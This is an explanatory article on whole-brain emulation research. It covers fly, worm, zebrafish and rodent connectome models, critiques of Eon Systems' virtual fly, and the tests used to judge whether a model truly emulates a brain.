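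The technical post is much more cautious than the announcement. It says the fly has only a few senses and behaviours, and that its 15-millisecond steps may be too slow for some actions. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, whereas Eon uses only a few. Eon concludes that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Andregg's announcement also included some caveats, for example that the fly cannot form long-term memories.

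Critics argued that the video could not show whether the brain model worked. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written soon after the announcement, points out that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's makers had already published a video of similar behaviour produced without a connectome.

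Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The body's controllers can also turn a badly timed signal into a normal-looking step, which would hide the brain model's mistakes.

Andregg responded to such criticism by telling The Verge that there are different levels of uploading. The essay's reply is that, by this definition, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so was any other model that used some anatomical wiring.

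### A worm connectome that makes a fly walk

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington used the roundworm's connectome to control the body of a fly, showing how little realistic walking can reveal about a brain model. Some of them had also worked on the fly walking circuit that Pugliese and colleagues described, so they were not hostile to connectome models in general. They cited an X post by Eon's co-founder as an example of the claims that had attracted public interest.

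The model started with the worm's 302 neurons. The researchers set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and its sign from the transmitter the neuron releases, without training any of these values. The fly body's 148 sensors reported the angles of its legs and body and how those angles were changing. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.

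The only trained part was a decoder, an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers, then turned those into commands for the 42 actuators that move the six legs. The researchers used reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to train it to copy the joint movements of real walking flies.

The combined model walked with very lifelike joint angles and coordination between the legs. The worm's neurons also produced regular rhythms, but this was because the stepping legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. A real worm has no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

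Brunton and colleagues explain that the worm's connectome served as a generic network with activity rich enough for the decoder to use. They expect a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because only the decoder was trained. They conclude that the model reveals nothing about worms or flies. Training the connectome's own synapses would have made the problem worse, because training could then have adjusted the supposed brain to fit the behaviour.

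This is a counterexample to the idea that a brain model must be right if it makes a body behave realistically. The sphinx walked convincingly even though its wiring came from the wrong animal and its senses were scrambled. It is not an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because its internal causes do not match a fly's, but nobody could tell that from watching only its legs.

### What the reviewers questioned

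The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews and an editorial assessment. The assessment called the evidence for the basic claim "solid" but asked for more analysis. One reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not tested their claim about random networks. They could have shuffled the worm's connections, or replaced the connectome with a random network or another simple system, and checked whether the fly still walked. The same reviewer noted that copying a stretch of steady walking might be an easy task.

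Two of the reviewers questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so their wiring might contain circuits that are useful for other rhythmic movements. If the decoder had turned a natural worm rhythm into fly steps, the result could still reveal something about how nervous systems coordinate limbs. One reviewer suspected that a similar result would be harder to get with behaviours such as navigating by sight.

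That reviewer also asked how the researchers would have discovered the problem if they had not already known about it. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, the virtual fly would probably have walked just as well, and they would have needed other evidence to tell whether the brain model was right.

These are good reasons not to dismiss all models that combine a connectome with a trained body. But realistic walking still fails as a test of emulation, because the model was a very poor emulation of a fly even if the worm's wiring helped produce the rhythm.

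### How far the lesson applies to Eon

Eon's fly is better grounded than the sphinx. It uses a fly connectome, sends taste signals to taste neurons, and reads the activity of descending neurons that experiments have linked to particular behaviours. Eon also did not train a new network to translate the brain model's activity into leg movements. If the researchers had randomly rewired the brain model, virtual dust might no longer have activated the grooming neurons.

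But the lesson applies fully to how Eon's fly walks. Its controllers can produce realistic steps without the connectome, so the steps are no evidence that the brain model is correct. The connectome contributes even less to movement in Eon's fly than in the sphinx, where the decoder had to use the worm neurons' activity to control every joint.

The lesson applies less to how the fly chooses between eating and grooming, since that depends partly on the wiring. The best evidence for this part comes from Shiu and colleagues' experiments on living flies, and the video adds little. A better use of the virtual body, which Eon Systems suggests, would be to predict what particular descending neurons do, so that experimenters could check the predictions in real flies.

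Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly. The network handled several kinds of movement and learned from less experience than networks with other layouts. This suggests that fly wiring may be a useful starting point for a controller. It doesn't show that the trained network works as the fly's brain does, because the training optimised movement.

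### Fly brains in video games

By September 2026, hobbyists could do something similar at home. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that programmers connected models based on fly connectomes to *Minecraft*, *Doom*, fighting games and trading bots. The *Minecraft* version is public on GitHub as fly-brain-minecraft, and its documentation, which Pinheiro cites, lists 176,422 neurons and about 6.3 million connections from the 2026 male fly map. The model leaves out connections with fewer than five synapses and uses the same simple type of neuron as Shiu and colleagues.

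The compressed wiring file is about 23 megabytes, small enough to come with the game. This shows that a connectome is cheap to copy and run once somebody has paid to map it, which is an important part of the economic case for emulation. It does not show that the model is accurate. Fly neurons did not evolve to respond to events in *Minecraft*, so a programmer has to decide which neurons each event should stimulate and what their output should do in the game.

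### Scoring what a model includes

There is no agreed test for when a model counts as an emulation. Eon Systems said in March that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

The most detailed existing proposal comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), whose website reduces a "minimal brain emulation" to five requirements. The model must include almost all the neurons, use an accurate connectome, represent different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single point with its own activity, and run at the timescale of spikes. According to the site, one co-author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon.

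People could disagree about whether a model meets these requirements. The website defines a "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons and 95% of the volume, while the full report requires 90% of the neurons. Shiu and colleagues simulated 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the later FlyWire map, or 91%, so their model meets the report's threshold but not the website's. It probably also fails the requirement for different cell types, since its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

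Zanichelli and colleagues also scored 12 well-known simulations from 0 to 3 on several dimensions. Their report describes ten dimensions, but its tables list eleven, seven for biology and four for behaviour. The table below shows the biological ones. The last column applies the scale's wording to the fly feeding and grooming model and is not a published score.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Fly model |
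|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | 2 or 3 |
| Share of neurons | Small circuit | Roughly the whole body | 2 |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons | 1 |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including new and lost connections | 0 |
| Detail within neurons | Undefined | Several compartments per neuron | 2 |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | 0 |
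| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | 2 |

The behavioural dimensions cover how complex the behaviour is, how much of the animal's personality the model captures, whether the model can handle unfamiliar situations, and how long it can keep learning. To get the top score for learning, a model must keep learning over years.

No simulation scored highly on everything, and some features were missing from all of them. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the simulations were strong on connectivity but that researchers had done little to validate their behaviour. The summary identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle, so faster computers alone would not fix this.

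Such scoring can expose exaggerated claims, such as calling a model without plasticity an "upload". But the biological scores mostly record what a modeller has included, so they must be combined with tests of what the model does.

### Scrambling the wiring

One such test is to scramble the connectome and run the model again. If the scrambled version works just as well, the original result was not evidence that the exact wiring mattered. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the circuits that move a fly's legs.

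They built models from two connectomes of male flies, each with just over 10,000 neurons, and stimulated DNg100, the same walking neuron that Pugliese and colleagues had used. They set connection strengths from synapse counts and fitted only three numbers, which applied to the whole network. They compared each real network with 30 rewired ones. Some kept only the total number of connections. The most restricted kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, and the number of connections between groups of neurons, where the neurons in each group shared a leg, side and developmental family.

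In one connectome, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real network, and in the other, 14 were. A regular rhythm in the motor neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on the fly's particular wiring. But the three-neuron walking circuit may still be how the real wiring produces its rhythm.

Coordination gave a very different result. A leg joint has muscles that pull in opposite directions, and to step properly the fly has to use them alternately. For 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, Guan and colleagues calculated

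*S = average of −(correlation between the two groups' activity)*,

counting a pair as zero if either group was barely active or one was much less active than the other. Perfect alternation gives a correlation of −1 and a score of 1. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best of their rewired versions scored 0.14 and 0.08.

The researchers traced this advantage to an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago, in which the signals that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Both real networks had this arrangement, but none of the rewired ones did. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscle groups, coordination collapsed, even when the swap barely changed the total excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received. In that case, the first connectome's score fell from 0.31 to about −0.08, meaning opposing muscles tended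 to be active together. Swapping inputs within the same muscle group preserved nearly 90% of the score.

Results from the second connectome pointed in the same direction but missed some of the standards the researchers had set in advance, partly because fewer motor neurons stayed active. The findings also depend on assuming that glutamate inhibits these neurons. In an earlier version of the simulations that treated glutamate as excitatory, the real network had no advantage over some of the rewired ones.

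This method can rule out the possibility that any similar network would give the same result, but it can't show that the result is true of the animal. Guan and colleagues still need to compare the timing their models predict with recordings from walking flies.

The choice of scrambled network also matters. Guan and colleagues cite work on trained networks in which the apparent benefits of a connectome's layout largely disappeared once the comparison networks kept the same number of connections per neuron. This is a reason for caution about the faster learning that Jin and colleagues reported, and why the sphinx paper needs the random control its reviewer requested.

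### Predicting hidden activity and interventions

Tests of a model's neural activity can catch errors that a realistic body hides. One test is to compare the model's predictions with neural activity that the modeller did not use to build it, as the zebrafish benchmark ZAPBench does. For the virtual fly, the critical essay and the Carboncopies Foundation both suggest checking the internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks which way a real fly's head is pointing. If the model's compass did not turn with the virtual fly, the brain model would be wrong even if the fly still found the banana.

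A model also needs a sensible pass mark, since two animals' brains never behave identically. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes measuring how closely brains resemble each other and judging the model against that. For example, if one fly's recordings predict another's with a noise-corrected score of 0.6, a model shouldn't need 0.9 to pass, but one that scores 0.3 is missing something the two flies share.

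However, good predictions do not prove that a model is an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how researchers trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks learned patterns in the recordings and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, although they included neither the worm's wiring nor any account of how its neurons work.

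Perturbation tests are harder to pass in this way. If a model has one neuron driving another when a third actually drives both, it could match every ordinary recording but would wrongly predict the effect of silencing the first neuron. Shiu and colleagues' fly experiments included many tests of this kind.

Even these tests cover only a small part of what a brain can do. The FlyWire map has about 9.7 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can try silencing every pair, let alone larger groups. A model might also pass when tested against a thirsty fly but fail against one that has just drunk. Perturbation tests are still the strongest evidence available that a model gets the causes right, especially if experimenters choose neurons and conditions that the modellers didn't expect.

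### Testing a wider range of behaviour

Behaviour is still worth testing, as long as the test covers far more than one familiar movement. Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. The test would include unfamiliar surroundings, threats and learning, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as mostly a concept so far. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), all current brain models fail it and are still trivial to tell from real animals.

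The sphinx might do well in a test that only involves walking in a straight line, but it cannot find food or learn where danger is. Each additional behaviour makes it harder for a decoder or a few hand-written rules to produce the right result by themselves. A wide range of behaviour is also the final goal in the backstop argument. But no finite set of tasks can show that a model will behave properly in every other situation, so researchers still need to test the internal causes of its behaviour.

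It would also help to know how reliable the tests are. No animal brain is fully understood, so the Carboncopies Foundation proposes building virtual brain tissue in which every connection and function is known. Researchers could collect simulated scans and recordings from this tissue, reconstruct the circuit from them and compare the result with the original, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on the 6502 chip. The sphinx could serve as the opposite test case. We already know it is wrong, so a validation method that gives it a high score is not measuring whether a model emulates a fly.

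## Fish brains, learning and recordings from the mapped animal

Almost all the worm and fly models run with fixed synapses, so they can't learn. Work on fish has begun to address this. In September 2026, neuroscientists published a study combining a fish circuit's wiring with the way its synapses change. Other teams recorded the brain activity of a young zebrafish while it was alive and are now mapping its brain.

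### One synapse under three rules

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse gets stronger when the neurons it connects are active together. Many synapses roughly follow this rule, but others are "anti-Hebbian" and get weaker instead.

Suppose that neuron A excites neuron B through a synapse with a strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that A can make B fire on its own only if the strength is above 0.8. Whenever something else makes B fire at the same moment as A, the synapse closes 10% of the gap between its current strength and 1. After *n* of these pairings, its strength is

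*1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ*,

which is 0.55 after one pairing, 0.785 after eight and 0.806 after nine. From then on, A can make B fire without help. The circuit has learned that A and B go together.

Two more synapses also start at 0.5. One follows the same rule but closes only 2% of the gap with each pairing, so it reaches just 0.58 after nine pairings. The other is anti-Hebbian and loses 10% of its strength each time, so it falls to 0.19 after nine. A perfect scan made before the training would show three identical synapses. A modeller needs to know each synapse's rule as well as its strength to predict how it will change, and the rule depends on chemistry that electron microscopes mostly miss.

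A scan made after training would show the first synapse at 0.806, and A would still make B fire in a model with frozen synapses. So an emulation without plasticity could keep the memories the brain had when it died, but could not form new ones.

Real memories probably involve many synapses at once. Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, start from a classic model in which each of *N* neurons is either active (+1) or inactive (−1) in a remembered pattern. With *Xᵢ* for the state of neuron *i* in a pattern, the strength of the connection between neurons *i* and *j* is

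*Jᵢⱼ = (1/√N) × (sum of XᵢXⱼ over all the stored patterns).*

Neurons excite each other if they are usually in the same state and inhibit each other if they are usually in opposite states. If the network starts close to a stored pattern, it settles into that pattern, as long as it stores fewer than about 0.14*N* patterns, where *N* is the number of neurons. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 140 memories, all in the same set of synapses. Storing a new memory changes every synapse slightly, so a frozen network cannot store new ones.

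### Learning and general intelligence

Frozen synapses did little harm in the fly feeding tests because a fly doesn't have to learn to extend its proboscis towards sugar. General intelligence depends much more on learning, because inborn circuits can't prepare people for the particular languages, jobs and people they will encounter. An emulated engineer with frozen synapses would know what the original knew on the day of the scan. The emulation could follow a conversation, but would forget it once the resulting neural activity faded.

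Such an emulation might still be useful. People with severe amnesia can reason well without forming new memories of events, and language models can pick up a task from a few examples while their weights stay fixed. But people with amnesia can usually still learn skills through practice, so their synapses do change. A machine that never learned permanently would not match humans across the full range of intellectual tasks.

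Good plasticity rules might also make up for a poor scan. If some of the connection strengths were wrong, the emulation could correct them by learning, as a person relearns a skill after an injury. This would help most with abilities that can be learned again from new experience. It would not restore a memory of a single event, but the backstop argument doesn't depend on preserving anyone's memories.

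### How an electric fish ignores its own signals

The elephantnose fish finds prey partly by sensing weak electric fields. It also produces electric pulses to scan its surroundings and communicate. These pulses are much stronger than the signals from prey, and the receptors that detect prey respond to each pulse for about a tenth of a second. If the brain shut out all input for that long, the fish would miss things it needs to detect.

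In electric fish, a part of the hindbrain called the electrosensory lobe learns the signal that the fish's own pulse produces and subtracts it. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how the physiologist Curtis Bell demonstrated this in a paralysed fish. The fish could still send the command to produce a pulse, and Bell delivered an artificial pulse each time it did. Neurons in the lobe responded strongly at first, but much less after many repetitions. The lobe receives a copy of each command, and anti-Hebbian synapses turn this copy into a "negative image" that cancels the expected signal. This makes unexpected signals, such as those caused by a nearby insect, easier to detect.

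In September 2026, Perks, Petkova and colleagues published a wiring diagram of this circuit in *Nature*, in *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*. Researchers already knew that some of the circuit's cells learn quickly and others slowly, but not why it needs both or how they work together. The new map shows that the circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, according to *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, the announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

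According to the study, fast cells adapt quickly but are easily misled by random noise, while slow cells provide stability. Suppose the fish's pulse causes 10 units of interference, and after each pulse a cell corrects its prediction by a fixed share of the remaining error. A fast cell that corrects half the error has only 1.25 units left after three pulses. A slow cell that corrects 5% still has 8.6 units left, and needs 14 pulses to get below 5. But if an insect adds 4 units to a single pulse after both cells have learned the interference, the fast cell's next prediction is off by 2 units and the slow cell's by only 0.2.

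This explanation required experiments on living cells as well as the wiring map, because electron microscope images don't show how fast a synapse learns. The map showed which cells connect to which, and so how the two kinds of learning fit together. Januszewski and Jain, whose Google team helped make the map, call the result "the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date".

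This is good evidence that researchers can add learning to a connectome model. But the circuit is only a small part of one brain, and neuroscientists had studied its single, well-defined job for decades. As with the fly's motion detectors, they knew what the circuit was for before they modelled it. Nobody knows the plasticity rules throughout a human brain as well. The work might benefit ordinary AI sooner, because AI models often forget much of what they have learned when they learn something new, a problem mentioned in the announcement.

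### Reading strength from the size of a synapse

Even if researchers knew all the rules, an emulation would need reasonable starting strengths for its synapses. Electron microscope images show how large a synapse is, but they don't show its strength directly. The usual measure of size is the area of the postsynaptic density, a dark patch on the receiving side that contains the receptors.

Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, tested whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. They recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, measured how strongly one affected the other, and then imaged the synapses between the same two cells. Strength increased linearly with size. This is useful for emulation because a scan that measures the size of every synapse could be used to estimate their strengths without any recordings.

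Other measurements suggest why the relationship exists and where it may be weaker. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs attached to the receiving neuron by thin necks. *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite* reports that larger spine heads have larger postsynaptic densities, which contain more receptors. The correlation between head volume and density area was 0.80 or higher in the hippocampus, cortex and striatum, but only 0.42 in the cerebellum. A long neck also weakens the signal before it reaches the cell body. A modeller would therefore need to measure the whole spine, and probably to calibrate the estimate separately for each brain region.

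Some older recordings are less encouraging. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* discusses experiments on pairs of neurons in rat cortex, whose responses varied 20-fold in size but were only weakly related to the number of synapses between them. The experimenters concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from differences in how likely each synapse was to release its transmitter. This doesn't contradict Holler and colleagues, who also measured the size of the synapses, but it is a problem for models that rely on counts. In one example from *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, a study of the fly's internal compass, the average count between the same two types of neuron ranged from 1 to 45, so the modellers set the basic strengths by tuning them.

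A synapse's strength can also change from moment to moment. The University of Zurich's UZH News reports that Holler and colleagues found several places in each synapse that can release transmitter at the same time, which lets the synapse regulate its strength more flexibly than scientists had thought. Size may therefore be a better guide to a synapse's typical strength than to its strength at any given moment. The review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that synapses also grow and shrink spontaneously, which casts doubt on the idea that each one permanently records something learned.

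Approximate connection strengths may still be enough. Goldt and colleagues assumed that a connectome would provide only rough estimates and asked when someone could work out a network's stored patterns from them. In their model networks, this depends on the size of the memory traces relative to the noise. Their method also assumes that the researcher knows the learning rule. An emulation has an easier task because it only has to recall its memories, without anyone decoding them from outside.

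*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* already uses the area of the postsynaptic density as a stand-in for synaptic strength when comparing a simulated cortex with an anatomical map. That seems reasonable for connections like the ones Holler and colleagues tested, but researchers still have to do the same difficult experiment for most other types of synapse.

### A zebrafish circuit that holds the eyes still

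Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, show how much can be predicted from rough synapse strengths. They mapped 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses in the hindbrain of a larval zebrafish. Players of the online game Eyewire helped by correcting the software's tracing. The region includes a circuit that stores the intended eye position. After a brief burst of signals moves the eyes, the circuit keeps firing to hold them in place.

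This kind of memory doesn't require plasticity, because the neurons keep each other active. Suppose a neuron's activity would fade over about one second by itself, and feedback from the network replaces a share *s* of what is lost. The activity then fades over a time of

*1 second / (1 − s)*.

The memory lasts about 10 seconds if *s* is 0.9 and about 20 seconds if *s* is 0.95. Starting from 0.9, making every synapse 12% stronger would push *s* above 1, and the activity would grow without limit. A circuit like this is very sensitive to errors in overall synaptic strength, however accurate the wiring diagram is.

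The modellers avoided this problem by setting the overall strength themselves. They assumed each connection's relative strength was its share of all the synapses onto the receiving neuron, then multiplied every strength by the same number, chosen to give long-lasting activity. Based on earlier studies, they treated one group of neurons as inhibitory and the rest as excitatory. They left out the other side of the brain. The only other values they fitted were how quickly a neuron's own activity fades and a scale for comparing the model with recordings.

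The model predicted that firing would depend on eye position most in the neurons that control the eye muscles, and hardly at all in those that receive balance signals. Recordings from other fish matched these predictions well, but did not clearly show one predicted detail, a split of the eye-muscle neurons into two clusters.

The model's predictions were poor when the researchers replaced the real connections with every place where two neurons came close to each other, and also when they shuffled the connections throughout the eye-movement network. But the network contains two groups of neurons, one mainly for each eye, and the model still matched the recordings when the researchers shuffled the connections within each group separately from those between the groups. The results therefore suggest that the predictions depended more on the broad pattern of wiring than on the exact connections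 between individual neurons.

A stricter test would compare each model neuron with the same neuron in the living fish. Vishwanathan and colleagues could not do this because the recordings came from different animals and the neurons could not be matched one to one. They could compare only groups of neurons, and a model can reproduce the spread of responses in a group while getting most of the individual neurons wrong.

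### Forecasting the activity of a whole brain

Larval zebrafish are small and transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) used this to create *ZAPBench*, a public test for models that predict brain activity. They held a six-day-old fish's head still under a microscope but left its tail free to control a virtual scene. For about two hours they showed it nine kinds of visual stimulus, such as drifting stripes and flashes of light. They recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons using the same kind of glowing calcium sensor as the Princeton worm experiment. They took one reading every 0.9 seconds, which is much too slow to show individual spikes.

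The task resembles weather forecasting. A model receives either the last four seconds or four minutes of activity and must predict every neuron's activity for the next 30 seconds. Its score is the average difference between predicted and actual brightness. The researchers set aside part of the recording for testing, including all the data from one kind of stimulus.

Most models did better than assuming that each neuron would continue at its recent average. It was harder to beat a second baseline, which predicted each neuron's average response to the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. With only four seconds of activity as input, 53 of 120 model runs beat this baseline when predicting 30 seconds ahead. Some of the brain's predictability therefore came from the repeating stimuli. Models given four minutes of activity did better at longer forecasts.

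Good forecasts are weak evidence of emulation here, as they were for the networks trained on worm recordings. Models that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as a similar model that also had access to other neurons' activity. A model that worked directly on the video of the brain gave the best forecasts from four seconds of activity, perhaps because it used information that the traces of individual neurons leave out.

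Progress since then has been clearer in computing efficiency than in accuracy. According to *Aster* (2026), the best human-designed model for predicting one step ahead from four seconds of activity had an average error of 0.0182. An AI research system designed a model that matched but did not beat this score, using 190 times less computing. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 on other zebrafish recordings, but its model predicts the probability of spikes instead of brightness, so the two scores aren't comparable.

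Nobody knows how low the error could go. Synapses release transmitter partly at random, and the microscope doesn't record smells, touch or neuromodulators, so even a perfect model would make mistakes. Lueckmann and colleagues also found that errors tended to be higher in the pallium, a region that probably helps with learning and memory. Activity there may be harder to predict, but differences in how active the neurons are could also affect the size of the errors.

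### Activity and wiring from one fish

After the recording, the ZAPBench team sliced the fish's brain and imaged it with an electron microscope. The same three institutions, Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google, now share a combined dataset called Fish Fire&Wire, probably from the same fish. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a map of about 140,000 neurons and their synapses in a six-day-old zebrafish, aligned cell by cell with recordings of its activity. The map includes the sense organs and the outputs to the muscles, so researchers can trace a signal from sensation to movement.

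With such data, researchers can fit a model to some of the fish's recordings and test it, neuron by neuron, on the rest. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), in which AI wrote forecasting programs for ZAPBench, suggests that the wiring map could help build better models.

Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets like this "exceptionally rare". A team has to record from most of a living brain, preserve it without losing track of the cells, and then match tens of thousands of glowing spots to cell bodies in the electron microscope images. Even in this tiny fish, the match is incomplete. If the two datasets come from the same animal, ZAPBench has activity for only about half as many neurons as the wiring map contains, though some of the unrecorded neurons may lie outside the brain.

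Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will be able to map ever larger brains but will record only a small share of their cells for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore depend on the kind of inference from structure and chemistry that Haspel and colleagues hope to learn from the worm. With a map and recordings from the same fish, researchers can try this inference on a vertebrate.

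The zebrafish maps are not finished. Janelia estimates that correcting the Fire&Wire map will take about 35 person-years, but a preliminary version was available by September 2026. Laboratories can request access if they agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027, so thorough published tests are probably at least a year away. Early analyses have begun. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a Harvard poster, identifies feedback circuits at several scales in a fish whose brain activity researchers had recorded before mapping its brain.

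A separate map called Fish1 provides some of the missing chemical information. Harvard and Google report that it contains 187,053 cell bodies from a seven-day-old fish, of which 26,915 are labelled as excitatory neurons and 14,510 as inhibitory ones. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection (2025)*, the accompanying paper, reports 30 million synapses and classifies most of them as excitatory, inhibitory or modulatory. Janelia does not list such labels among Fire&Wire's features, so modellers may have to combine excitatory and inhibitory labels from one fish with activity recordings from another.

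A week-old zebrafish also has a limited range of behaviour. Partly for this reason, Janelia is moving much of its research from flies to *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and has a richer social life. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the number of Janelia scientists working on the fish will probably grow from about ten to 100 or more.

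Even a finished map would show the synapses at only one moment, after the ZAPBench recording. During the recording, the experimenters changed how far each tail movement seemed to carry the fish, and it learned to swim harder or more gently to compensate. To find the rules behind such learning, researchers would have to look for shifts in the recorded activity that fixed synapses can't explain, or do experiments on other living fish.

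## Simulated rodent cortex and the Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project is the best-known attempt to simulate mammalian brain tissue. Unlike the zebrafish teams, who recorded a brain and are mapping it before they model it, the project began without a map. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, in partnership with IBM, which supplied the supercomputer. He planned to start with a small column of rat cortex (the brain's outer layer) and work up to whole brains. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

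Nobody had a connectome of even one such column, and Markram bet that he could do without one. Researchers would measure a sample of neurons, work out general rules for how they connect, and use a computer to generate the rest. If this worked, it would greatly strengthen the backstop argument. The argument requires only a generic human brain, so with good enough rules nobody would have to scan a whole one.

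### A block of cortex generated from rules

The first detailed results took ten years. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of about 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, from the area that senses touch on the hind leg. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

The data came from many animals. The researchers had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex and traced the full shapes of 1,009 of them. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. To fill the block, they copied the traced neurons with slightly altered branch angles and lengths, and placed each copy at a suitable depth. Every model neuron has many electrical compartments and up to 13 kinds of ion channel, which puts the model at level 5 on Sandberg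 and Bostrom's scale.

Software then generated the wiring. It first found about 638 million points where one neuron's output fibre passed close enough to another neuron to form a synapse. This was roughly 17 times the number of synapses in the finished block, so the software had to delete most of them. It removed a random share, then any connections with too few contacts, because connected cortical neurons usually share several synapses. Finally, it deleted more connections at random until the rest matched measured averages, such as the spacing of synapses along a fibre.

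The result is a plausible piece of rat cortex, but not a copy of a particular one. The researchers generated 42 versions, each with different connections between individual neurons. Because no neuron in the model corresponds to an individual real one, experimenters can test it only by comparing broad types of neuron and overall patterns of activity. Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, could silence a neuron in their fly model and then silence neurons of the same type, often only a few cells, in a living fly.

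### Which activity patterns the model matched

The model's best result was a prediction about how calcium affects neural firing. Calcium in the fluid around neurons affects how readily synapses release their transmitter, and experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. The model neurons fired together in slow bursts at that high level, but irregularly at a lower one. Markram and colleagues then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change.

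The researchers also compared the model with earlier experiments on living animals, without adjusting its parameters to fit. In one test, they sent a pulse through 60 simulated input fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons tended to respond first. However, too few model neurons reduced their firing. In other tests, the model reproduced short, precisely timed sequences of spikes. It also reproduced a mixture of neurons that fire in step with the surrounding population and neurons that don't.

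"Without adjusting its parameters" slightly overstates the result. The researchers ran these tests at calcium levels close to the point where the model switches between bursts and irregular firing, usually about 1.25 millimolar. They cite measurements of 0.9 to 1.1 millimolar in living brains, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. When they repeated one test at 1.0, the precisely timed sequences disappeared. So the model matched the animals only after the researchers chose favourable conditions, although a single choice that works for several experiments is much better than a separate adjustment for each.

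Markram and colleagues report that the model clearly failed to reproduce UP and DOWN states, in which living cortex switches between periods of activity and near silence. They suspect these states require neuromodulators, other brain regions or neurons that produce rhythms on their own.

The model was not designed to learn or produce behaviour. It had no plasticity, neuromodulation, direct electrical connections between neurons, or body, and its only external input was a set of artificial pulses. Matching patterns of activity is also a fairly weak test, since Jonas and Kording found brain-like rhythms and correlations in a video game processor. The calcium prediction is stronger evidence because the researchers changed something in the model and then checked the effect in real tissue.

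### The Human Brain Project

Markram next led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which was far larger. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship research programmes, each expected to cost about a billion euros over ten years. The bid's most famous promise was a computer simulation of the human brain.

Supporters argued that neuroscience was producing far more results than anyone could put together, and that building a simulation would expose the gaps and contradictions. For example, published estimates of neuron density in rat cortex ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 per cubic millimetre. When Markram and colleagues tried to build Blue Brain's simulated block of cortex, they realised that even the highest figure was too low to account for the number of synapses. They counted again and found about 109,000.

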